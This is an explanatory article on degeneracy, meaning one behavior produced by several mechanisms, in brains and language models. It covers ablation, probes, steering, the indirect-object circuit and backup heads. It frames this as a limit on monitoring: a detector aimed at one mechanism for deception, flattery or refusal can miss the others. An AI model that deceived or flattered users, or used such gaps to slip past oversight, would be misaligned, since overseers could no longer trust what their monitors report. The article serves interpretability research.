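# Degeneracy in language models: when one behavior has several mechanisms

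## What does degeneracy mean, and how does it differ from redundancy?

Degeneracy is a term from biology for the ability of structurally different parts to produce the same function. It does not imply decline. Biologists apply the term to genes, immune cells and brain regions, and it may also apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A mechanism in such a model is the parts of the network that produce a behavior, together with the computation they perform. A model may refuse a harmful request, flatter a user or deceive one, and each of these behaviors could come from one mechanism or several. The number of mechanisms matters in practice because a detector or correction aimed at one can miss the others.

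A literate adult can read the word "mint" aloud either by applying the rules of spelling or by recognizing the whole word and retrieving its pronunciation. Seghier and Price (2018), in *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*, describe this as a well-known case of degeneracy. They write that how far a person relies on either route depends on how that person learned to read ("look and say" or "sound it out"), on practice and on proficiency. A listener who hears "mint" cannot tell which route the reader took, but some other words can be read correctly by only one route. An invented word such as "blint" has no stored pronunciation, so the reader has to apply the rules, while "yacht" breaks the rules, so the reader has to recognize it.

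In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to "perform the same function or yield the same output", a definition that later authors repeat. Kelso (2012), in *Multistability and metastability*, credits them with evidence ranging from the genetic code to social communication, where people have endless ways to convey one message. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* also uses the genetic code as its example. RNA has 64 three-letter codons for only 20 amino acids, and the codons UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all yield the amino acid serine. If a mutation changes the last letter of one of these codons, it still yields serine. Changing the middle letter to A, however, affects the codons differently, turning UCU into a codon for tyrosine and UCA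 into a stop signal.

Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, defines degenerate parts as those that do similar things under some conditions and distinct things under others. For example, cells can break down glucose through two pathways, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, which can substitute for each other although their total effects on the cell differ. Physicists used the word first, in a similar sense. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, explains that two electron orbitals of the hydrogen atom are degenerate because they have the same energy, though they place the electron differently in space. An electric or magnetic field removes the degeneracy. Philosophers have a related idea, multiple realization, which is the claim that different kinds of mechanism can produce the same kind of state or function. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive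 Functions*, argues that neuroscientists have proposed a biologically based version of it.

### Redundancy and reuse

Redundancy means having identical copies of a part, which do the same thing in all conditions. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, uses boats to illustrate how degeneracy differs. A boat with sails and oars is degenerate because it has two different means of propulsion, while a twin-engine boat is redundant. Either boat can still move if one of its two means of propulsion fails. But an empty fuel tank stops both engines, whereas the boat with sails and oars can still be rowed when there is no wind.

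Engineers tend to build in redundancy. Whitacre, following Edelman and Gally, observes that they give each component one predetermined job and add spares for robustness, so that cause and effect stay clear. In evolved systems, nobody assigns the jobs. Language models fall somewhere between, because people design the architecture but training determines what the parts do. We therefore can't tell from the design whether two parts are copies, or what either of them is for.

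The difference also affects how a whole system behaves. Whitacre describes a model in which each agent can do two tasks but only one at a time. If the agents' abilities partly overlap, an agent from a neighboring task can help with a shortage, and a third agent can then take its place. Through a chain of such moves, spare capacity in one part of the system can help with a shortage far away. Agents with identical abilities can only relieve each other. Whitacre also reports an earlier simulation of genes and proteins, in which systems of redundant proteins withstood mutations but had access to few new traits. Systems of degenerate proteins withstood mutations and had access to more new traits, even though the sum of protein functions was the same.

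Some neuroscientists use "redundancy" in another sense, as the opposite of efficiency. For Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, the ability to lift a cup with either hand is degeneracy, and lifting it with both hands when one would do is redundancy. They put numbers on this by treating the brain as a system that infers the causes *s* of what it senses, starting from prior beliefs *P(s)* and arriving at posterior beliefs *Q(s)*. Degeneracy is the entropy of *Q*, or how evenly belief spreads over the possible causes. Redundancy is the distance from *P* to *Q*, and the two obey

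redundancy = E_Q[−ln P(s)] − E_Q[−ln Q(s)],

where the last term is the degeneracy. If both hands seem equally likely beforehand and equally likely afterwards, degeneracy is ln 2 (one bit) and redundancy is zero. If the evidence then settles on the right hand, the values swap. This is a coherent scheme, but it measures beliefs, and it does not ask whether two parts are copies. The copy sense is the one that matters for comparing mechanisms inside a network.

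Reuse is the reverse of degeneracy, because one part contributes to several behaviors. Biologists also call it multifunctionality or pluripotentiality. Kelso's example is the jaw, tongue and teeth, which are used for both speaking and chewing. He pairs it with an example of degeneracy, writing with a pen attached to the big toe. When a system has both properties, the map from parts to functions is many-to-many. A hand can write and lift a cup, and a foot can also write, though less well, and kick a ball. A person who has lost the use of a hand may still write, so the ability to write does not show that the hand is intact. The same loss also affects cup-lifting, so an injury that impairs cup-lifting need not be to a part specialized for it. Kelso concludes that degeneracy and multifunctionality rule out any one-to-one mapping between structure and function.

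### A worked example

Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and a behavior that occurs in two contexts. In context 1 either component is enough, but in context 2 only A works. In reading, for example, A could be the spelling rules and B whole-word recognition. Context 1 could then be the word "mint", and context 2 the invented word "blint". The table shows the result of removing each component, first from this network and then from one where B is an exact copy of A.

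| Removed | Context 1, B differs from A | Context 2, B differs from A | Context 1, B is a copy of A | Context 2, B is a copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Behavior occurs | Behavior occurs | Behavior occurs | Behavior occurs |
| A | Behavior occurs | Behavior lost | Behavior occurs | Behavior occurs |
| B | Behavior occurs | Behavior occurs | Behavior occurs | Behavior occurs |
| A and B | Behavior lost | Behavior lost | Behavior lost | Behavior lost |

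The degenerate network and the redundant one differ in a single cell, the removal of A in context 2. An experimenter who works only in context 1 therefore cannot tell them apart. Removing one component at a time in that context has no effect, so the experimenter may conclude that neither component has a role. Only removing both corrects this mistake. Seghier and Price apply the same logic to brain damage, where if a task can run on either of two sets of regions, a deficit appears only when a patient has lost both.

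If A and B behave differently in even one context in the table, they are not copies. Matching behavior in every tested context doesn't prove that they are copies, because they might differ in the next one, so it then helps to compare the parts directly inside the network. Real results are also messier than the table, since behaviors weaken by degrees and removing a part can cause damage unrelated to its normal job.

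### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions.

Each token position has a running vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. The text passes through a stack of layers, and in every layer a number of components read from the residual stream and add their own output to it. Some of these components are multilayer perceptrons, small networks that work on one position at a time and mainly combine and recall information. The others are attention heads, which move information from one position to another. To decide how much a position *d* should take from an earlier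 position *s*, a head computes the score

x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω is a matrix that belongs to the head. The head then converts its scores into weights that sum to one and draws mostly on the positions with the largest weights. So what a head does on a given input depends on what earlier components have put into the residual stream.

Each component adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream is the sum of all earlier contributions. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think this design allows several mechanisms to exist side by side. A contribution stays available to later layers unless some component cancels it, and no central part has to reconcile contributions that duplicate or contradict one another. They add that the architecture does not require mechanisms to coexist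 in this way. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has several mechanisms for a given behavior.

The numbers in a residual stream are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property seems to vary. Queloz and Beckmann cite a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in one of Anthropic's models in 2024. It responded to the bridge across languages, paraphrases and images. Steering means adding a direction *v* to the model's activity, so that x becomes x + αv for some strength α. When the researchers steered along the bridge direction, the model repeatedly brought up the bridge.

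Such directions are one example of a feature, a unit of internal activity that researchers take to represent something. Single neurons make poor features because most respond to many unrelated things. The network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. Researchers often get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activity as a few active features from a very large set. They hope each feature represents something a person can name.

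A feature's label is a short description, such as "deception", now often written by another language model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) applied a labeling procedure designed for sparse autoencoders to the signals that steer attention heads towards one token or another. They collected the contexts in which a signal was strongest, had a language model propose a description, and had a model judge whether the description fitted those contexts better than random ones. By a statistical test, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B (all small models with public weights). A label that passes does better than chance but may not cover everything the signal does, and Franco and colleagues themselves call their interpretations suggestive.

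A probe starts with a property the researcher already has in mind. The researcher records the model's activity on, say, a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier is usually linear. It computes w·x + b, where *x* is the recorded activity, and reports "true" if the result is above zero, so *w* is a direction in the space of possible activity. If the classifier scores well, the information is present in the activity, but the model might not use it.

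Ablation tests whether a model uses a component or direction to produce a behavior. The researcher sets the component's output to zero or to an average value, or removes a direction *v* of length one by replacing the activation vector x with x − (x·v)v, and checks whether the behavior changes. In one experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. When the experimenters suppressed the model's internal features for preeclampsia, its top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis of biliary disease.

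Ablation is the operation in the A/B table, so it has the same limitation. If ablating a component has no effect, the component may be idle, or another may have compensated for it. Steering has the opposite limitation. A success shows that adding a direction is one way to produce a behavior, but not how many other ways the model has.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's performance on a task. Its size depends heavily on the search method. For one task in GPT-2 Small, Franco and colleagues' method returned circuits with an average of 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for its predecessor. Two circuits that look different may therefore reflect two mechanisms in the model, or the same mechanism with its boundary drawn differently.

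### Different networks, different inputs, or one input

The statement "this behavior has several mechanisms" can describe three situations, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Separately trained networks may arrive at different solutions. A rhythm-generating circuit in the crustacean stomach is the biological model for this. Bernard reproduces a simulation of two versions of the circuit that have very different ion channels and synapses but fire in nearly the same pattern. He suggests writing the relation between input and output as y = f_i(x), with a separate function for each individual *i*. A drug that blocks one type of channel might then weaken the rhythm in one animal and do nothing in the next, and the average effect would describe neither animal. Language models show something similar. Franco and colleagues studied unfinished sentences like "While Justin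 and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the right continuation is "Justin", and traced a circuit for each sentence separately. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller clusters that depended on the wording, for instance whether the sentence opened with "While" or "Then". The two models differ in training data and design, so the difference in their circuits may not be due to chance in training. The models could also have differed from each other if each had used a single mechanism for all inputs.

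"Degeneracy" has another meaning in the study of loss landscapes. A loss landscape is the loss, the error that training reduces, as a function of the network's weights. In this context, degeneracy means that many different settings of the weights give the same loss. The resulting networks may or may not contain different mechanisms.

One network may also handle different inputs by different means, as the GPT-2 result also shows. In both clusters, the same attention head in the tenth layer does the final step, copying the right name to the output. If the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair", which the copying head picks up. If the right name comes first, that cue is useless, and the copying head receives more general signals about parallel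 structure instead. Whether circuits that share their last component but differ before it count as two mechanisms, or as one mechanism with two sources of input, depends on how much overlap the definition of a mechanism allows. Either way, anyone monitoring the model faces the risk that a signal found on one type of sentence may be absent on the other. Averaging over both types does not help. Bernard compares such averages to the mean output of a noisy square-root machine that, when given 4, returns about 2 half the time and about −2 the other half. That mean is close to zero, which is not a square root of 4.

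In the remaining case, several mechanisms are active at once on a single input. They may be cooperating, which is easy to mistake for degeneracy. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Queloz and Beckmann use this example to distinguish pathways that have to combine from circuits that would each be enough alone. Only the second kind is degenerate. The A/B table would reveal components that have to combine, because removing either one in context 1 would end the behavior. Language models do seem to contain circuits that are each enough alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several for the same task, with very little overlap.

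An alternative mechanism that could produce the behavior on its own may still be inactive on the input being studied. Queloz and Beckmann describe backup heads in GPT-2 Small that compensate when an experimenter suppresses one of the heads that copy names. A backup that becomes active only after the suppression is part of what the network can do, but it did not contribute to the original answer. Ablation alone cannot distinguish such a backup from a mechanism that was already active, so the experimenter also has to measure what the backup contributes while the network is intact.

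## How was degeneracy found in brains, and what tests came from it?

Neuroscientists looked for degeneracy in animals long before anyone looked for it in language models. Some of their clearest evidence comes from the circuit in the crustacean stomach that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Because the circuit has few neurons and biologists know how they connect, researchers can build a computer model of it, run the model with many different settings and see which ones produce the rhythm.

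Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated all 20,250,000 versions of a model circuit with three neurons and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, ranging from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance). Each neuron could be one of five or six types with different mixes of ion channels. This gave 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths for each of the 150 combinations of neurons.

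The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%. Prinz and colleagues then took 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, from recordings of 99 lobsters, and kept only the circuits in which all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths, including zero. In one pair of circuits with nearly the same activity, every conductance in the comparison differed at least threefold.

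Prinz and colleagues also picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and collected the others that came within 10% of each on all 15 features. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapses still varied over the full range, so a loose standard does not explain the variety. But the settings did depend on one another. Almost 98% of all combinations failed the strict test, so a synapse strength that works in one circuit can spoil the rhythm in another. One synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed.

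These results come from a model, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits can show that real animals vary this much. Prinz and colleagues do cite recordings in which the conductances of the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals. They also ran each circuit under only one condition. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, point out that the simulation therefore shows how many solutions exist and how far apart they are, but not whether the circuits would still behave alike after a disturbance. A follow-up, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 such models, disturbed each one, and found that the rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels.

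Paclet and Duprat find a more direct demonstration in an experiment on crabs that Powell and colleagues published in 2021. Crabs have a second stomach rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm. An experimenter can start it by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide, and the two resulting versions look alike but involve different neurons. When Powell and colleagues added a hormone, the two versions responded differently, even though the hormone acted on the same current in the same neuron both times. Input from a sensory nerve had similar effects on both versions, so an experimenter who used only that input would have found no difference between them.

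### Evidence from people

Much of the evidence for degeneracy in humans comes from brain scanners, which show where activity rises while a person does a task. In 2006 Yiyuan Tang and colleagues scanned native Chinese and native English speakers while they did simple arithmetic with the same Arabic numerals. The study was small, with 12 English speakers living in the Chinese city of Dalian and 12 local students, according to Holden (2006) in *Numbers on the Brain*. During addition, the English speakers relied largely on language areas in the left hemisphere, while the Chinese speakers used visual areas and premotor areas, which help to prepare movements. de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, count this as degeneracy because the groups performed equally well, although their summary swaps the two groups.

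*The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* (2013) compared the extra brain activity that larger multiplication problems cause in adults educated in China and the United States. The Chinese participants showed more of it in areas that process speech sounds, and the Americans showed more in an area associated with calculation procedures. A plausible explanation is that the Chinese participants recalled memorized verbal facts, while the Americans worked out more of the answers. These results are evidence against a general rule that Chinese speakers calculate visually and English speakers verbally. The difference between the groups seems to depend on the operation and on how people learned it.

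Both studies compare one group of people with another, so they do not show that a single brain contains both mechanisms. De Wit and Matheson cite braille reading as evidence that a single brain can have two mechanisms. In one experiment, sighted volunteers wore blindfolds and practiced braille intensively for five days. Magnetic stimulation then showed that their visual cortex had become causally involved in touch, which it had not been before. Other evidence comes from people who function normally and learn only by accident that large parts of their brain are missing, for instance because of excess fluid in the skull. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* mentions several well-known cases. They show that human brains can develop in very different ways and still do the same things, but not that a typical brain has a spare mechanism available.

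### What degeneracy did to lesion logic

Before brain scanners existed, neurologists learned what brain areas do mainly from patients with lesions (local damage). In the 19th century, Paul Broca described a man who lost almost all his speech after damage to an area at the front of the left hemisphere but still understood much of what others said. It seems simple to infer from such cases that if damage to an area removes an ability, the area was necessary for it.

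When brain scans became available, researchers hoped to combine them with lesion studies to identify the areas that were both necessary and sufficient for a task, according to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018). Lesions would show which areas were necessary. Scans of healthy people would show which areas were sufficient, since those people could do the task with the areas that were active.

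Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2002 that degeneracy undermines the plan to find a brain area that is both necessary and sufficient for a function. If either of two systems is enough for a task, damage to only one has no visible effect, so neither would appear necessary in a lesion study, even though a person may use one of them every day. An area is necessary only if it belongs to every system that can do the task, and there may be no such area. Even if there is one, it may not be enough by itself. Genon and colleagues quote the resulting conclusion that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for a given function.

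Degeneracy can explain why studies report conflicting results. Genon and colleagues give the example of recalling that two items belong together. A person can store the pair as a single unit or store two items and a link between them, and the second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. One study may therefore find that the hippocampus matters for this kind of recall while another finds that it does not, and both can be right about their own participants.

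Degeneracy also leads to predictions about patients. Seghier and Price expect quick recovery from damage to one system if healthy people switch easily between that system and another. If healthy people can learn the second system only with practice, recovery should take about as long as the practice. They also cite lesion studies in which damage to two reading pathways impaired reading more than damage to one. Sajid and colleagues make the general prediction that joint damage can do more harm than the sum of the separate injuries.

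### Removing one part, then two

Single ablation is the experimental version of a lesion. If removing one part changes a behavior, the part had some causal influence on it under those conditions, but the change may not reveal what the part normally does. In patients, a stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied, so an area can appear responsible for a problem caused by damage to its neighbor. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* (2018) describes this difficulty and adds that damage in one place can disrupt a distant, intact area.

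Animal experiments allow precise ablation, but silencing one area can still disturb others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an area of the zebra finch brain that is active during song. Suddenly silencing this area disrupts singing immediately, yet birds with permanent damage to it recover. Sudden silencing disturbs circuits that receive input from the area, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much singing depends on it.

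If ablating a part has no apparent effect, the part may be idle, a backup may have taken over (as can happen in language models), or the test may have missed the deficit. Surgeons once thought that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the two halves of the brain, had no effect on behavior. In 1962 researchers tested each half separately and found deficits.

For these reasons a single ablation neither proves nor refutes degeneracy. Rathour and Narayanan (2019), in *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, call it a common misconception that a degenerate system must compensate for any loss. The result depends partly on timing, since an animal that has lacked a gene since conception has had time to adapt and one that loses the protein suddenly has not. It also depends on how strictly the experimenter defines the function. Some neurons in the hippocampus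 resonate, meaning they respond most strongly to input at a certain frequency, and several types of ion channel can produce resonance. A neuron with two such types still resonates after losing either one, but the frequency may change. An experimenter who had defined the function as resonance at the original frequency would then record a deficit.

Joint ablation can reveal parts that cover for each other, as removing both A and B did in the earlier table. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons in both halves of the front of the brain predicted the coming movement. Briefly silencing one side disturbed that activity, but it soon recovered. When the experimenters silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could therefore maintain the plan, and the intact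 side could restore it in the other.

The recovery in that experiment matters because losing a behavior after removing both parts does not show that either part is enough alone. Suppose ten components each add one unit to a signal, and a behavior needs at least nine units. Removing any one component leaves nine units and the behavior continues, but removing any two leaves eight and it stops. No component could produce the behavior by itself, yet the result is the same as if two parts could substitute for each other. The number of possible experiments also grows quickly with the number of components removed together, since a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

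### Leaving one part in place

To test whether a part is sufficient on its own, the experimenter reverses the procedure, disabling everything except that part and checking whether the behavior remains. Every component in the ten-component example would fail this test. If two parts that do not overlap both pass, the system has at least two ways to produce the behavior.

Whether a reduced circuit is sufficient depends on which output is tested. Paclet and Duprat describe a simulation by Cattaert and colleagues in which a spinal network of 12 neurons and 30 synapses moved an elbow with two opposing muscles. A much reduced version that kept the feedback from muscle-length sensors could still make smooth movements, though over a far smaller range. Only the complete network produced the three-burst pattern of muscle activity that accompanies fast movements.

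Like a backup head, a part that passes this test may still play no role in the intact system. Disabling everything else also puts the system in a state it never normally enters, where the remaining part may behave differently.

### Double dissociation

Two functions doubly dissociate if each can be disturbed while the other stays intact. In the classic case, Broca's patient could understand speech but hardly speak, whereas patients with damage further back in the left hemisphere often speak fluently but incoherently and understand poorly. A single dissociation would be weaker evidence that the functions are separate, because speaking might simply be harder than understanding, so that any damage would impair it first. Difficulty alone cannot explain a double dissociation.

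Double dissociation compares two functions, while degeneracy concerns one function that different parts can produce. To test for degeneracy, a researcher can look for conditions in which only one of the parts works. In reading, a person who lost the spelling rules should be unable to read "blint" but still able to read "yacht", and a person who lost whole-word recognition should show the opposite pattern. Either person should still be able to read an ordinary word such as "mint". The result for "mint" points to degeneracy, because the results for "blint" and "yacht" would be the same if each mechanism handled its own words and reading "mint" required both. Researchers have also applied double dissociation to types of sycophancy in language models.

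Critics object that a single distributed network can also produce a double dissociation. David Plaut showed this in 1995 with an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to another set, which corrected errors in a word's meaning, impaired concrete words more. The network used all its connections for both types of word, but concrete words had richer meanings in the model and so depended more on the error correction.

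*From Action to Cognition* (2021) defends lesion studies by arguing that their main contribution is to separate functions, wherever in the brain these are located. This answers the complaint that damage to the same place affects patients differently. It does not fully answer Plaut, because his network showed a double dissociation between two types of word without having a distinct mechanism for each. A double dissociation shows that two functions depend on the parts of a system to different degrees. Other evidence, such as whether each set of parts is sufficient alone, is needed to decide whether the difference is large enough to count as two mechanisms.

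### Transfer between conditions

In a transfer test, the researcher finds a probe, direction or circuit in one condition and tries it in another. For example, a probe for false statements about geography might also detect false statements about medicine. If it does, the activity in the two conditions shares something the probe can read, but this may be only a by-product. Hu and colleagues note that in human vision, scientists can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. A transfer test with steering or ablation gives more direct evidence about the mechanism because it changes the behavior.

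Failed transfer is harder to interpret. The two conditions may involve different mechanisms, or the probe may be poor. A small calculation shows how a poor probe can hide a shared signal. Suppose that in both conditions a false statement moves the model's activity by one unit along a first axis, and that random variation has a standard deviation of one unit on each axis. In condition 1 the false statements also happen to be longer, which moves the activity by three units along a second axis. The best linear probe for condition 1 then computes

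score = x₁ + 3x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the positions on the two axes. It relies mostly on length. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.0. In condition 1 the probe reaches 0.99. In condition 2, where all statements have the same length, it falls to 0.59. A probe that used only the first axis would score 0.76 in both.

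The model in this example represents falsehood in one way, but a researcher who saw the AUROC drop from 0.99 to 0.59 might conclude that it does so in two. To reduce this risk, the researcher can train a new probe in condition 2 to check whether the information is present there. Training a probe on both conditions together can also reveal a shared direction that the first probe missed. Balancing the examples for length, topic and wording before any training helps too. If the conditions still require different probes, separate mechanisms become more likely, but interventions are needed to confirm that the model uses what the probes detect.

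### Measuring degeneracy

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed measures of degeneracy and redundancy in 1999 that do not require anyone to decide in advance which parts are structurally different. They consider a system *X* of *n* components and an output *O*. A subset of *k* components is written X_j^k, where *j* says which of the possible subsets it is. The measures rest on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

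MI^P(X_j^k; O) = H(X_j^k) + H(O) − H(X_j^k, O).

*H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty, and the last term is the uncertainty about the subset and the output together. The superscript *P* stands for perturbation. The experimenter injects random noise into one subset at a time and measures how much information about that noise reaches the output, because mutual information alone does not show the direction of cause and effect.

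Redundancy compares what the components convey one at a time with what the whole system conveys:

R(X; O) = Σ_j MI^P(X_j^1; O) − MI^P(X; O).

If each component affects the output independently, the two terms are equal and *R* is zero. The more the effects overlap, the larger *R* becomes. Degeneracy takes subsets of every size into account:

D_N(X; O) = Σ_k [⟨MI^P(X_j^k; O)⟩ − (k/n) MI^P(X; O)].

The angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of size *k*, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *k* = *n*. The *N* is part of the measure's name. D_N would be zero if half the components conveyed half the information, a third of them conveyed a third, and so on. It is high when the whole system conveys a lot of information and fairly small subsets convey much of it.

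The next table applies the formulas to three invented systems of four components. In each, disturbing any one component conveys one unit of information. In the third, any two components together can produce every change in the output that all four can.

| System | One component | Two | Three | All four | R | D_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Interchangeable copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
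| Partly overlapping components | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The partly overlapping system has less redundancy and more degeneracy than the copies, as the definitions intend. But the formula also gives the copies a degeneracy above zero, contrary to Paclet and Duprat's statement that the degeneracy of a fully redundant system cancels out completely. A positive D_N therefore cannot rule out copies, and it can be interpreted only alongside *R*. With two components, D_N always equals half of *R*, so it adds no information. It could not have distinguished the degenerate network from the redundant one in the A/B example, where the difference appeared only in a second context.

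Paclet and Duprat caution that *R* subtracts synergy, the information that components convey only in combination. A value of zero can therefore mean that the components are independent or that redundancy and synergy cancel out. They also note that the measures assume an output that does not feed back into the system. A language model meets this assumption while it computes one token, but that token then becomes part of the next input.

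### From a test result to a mechanism

Paclet and Duprat set three conditions for establishing degeneracy. Researchers must identify several solutions that produce the same behavior, describe each one's internal organization, and test them in contexts for which they were not selected. The last condition guards against circularity. If a search keeps only circuits that succeed on certain inputs, their agreement on those inputs does not show whether they are equivalent. The pyloric simulation is incomplete by this standard because it applied no disturbance. The gastric mill experiment comes closer, though Paclet and Duprat would like the test repeated in a circuit connected to a body.

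They also argue that degeneracy is always relative to a system, an output and a disturbance. On their account, the two gastric mill circuits are degenerate with respect to the hormone and redundant with respect to the sensory input. That follows if redundancy means having the same effect under a given disturbance. If it means having identical copies, the circuits are not redundant, because copies would have responded to the hormone in the same way. Their similar responses to the sensory input then show only that different mechanisms can react alike.

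Hu and colleagues examine a later step, moving from a successful intervention to a claim about how a network works. They distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablation may show that reading "blint" depends on a certain part, but that part could apply the spelling rules or merely identify the letters. A reader who has lost only the rules should still name the letters correctly, while a reader who cannot identify letters should fail at both tasks. Hu and colleagues recommend stating such predictions before the intervention, including which quantities inside the network should change and which should not.

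Once several parts have plausible roles, researchers need to test how those parts depend on one another. In the mouse experiment, this meant comparing the effect of silencing one side with the effect of silencing both. The answer can also depend on the method, since the results of replacing activity inside a language model vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the output. Hu and colleagues therefore treat even the choice of part, whether a neuron, a feature or a whole circuit, as a hypothesis that later results may overturn. They cite work in which a circuit's components changed during training while its algorithm stayed much the same. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders several times and got different individual features, but the features occupied similar regions of the space of activity.

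## Can one language model hold several circuits for the same task?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from a single task, called indirect object identification. The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary", the indirect object, or the person who receives something. The task suits circuit research because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. The sentences that Franco and colleagues traced one at a time also come from this task.

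Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the task and looked for the circuit that performs it in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the main measure was the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

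### The 2022 circuit and its backup heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they swapped its contribution for the one it makes on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how the logit difference changed. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others use that information to turn the final step away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as well but lower their scores, so they work against the right answer. (The number before the point is the layer, counting from zero, and the number after it is the head.)

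Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the right name. They called the eight strongest of these backup heads. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subject of each clause. Because these four behaved differently from the name movers, the arrangement fits degeneracy better than redundancy.

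The backups also complicate the usual test of a circuit, faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. With all other heads held at their average activity, the 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues point out that a faithful circuit may be incomplete. If a model contains two separate circuits and answers correctly when either one succeeds, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score without discovering the other.

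They therefore added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of parts *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, and compares what is left:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|,

where *F* is the average logit difference. A large gap means that the model has something the circuit lacks. The gap stayed small when they removed random heads or whole groups of heads. When they searched for the worst case, it rose to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the most detailed circuit of its time still left out parts that could do much of the task.

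### Compensation without a second mechanism

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt they replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output on another prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's top answer. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. The effect was strongest when they replaced the output of a middle layer, with later layers restoring about 70% of what the top answer's logit had lost.

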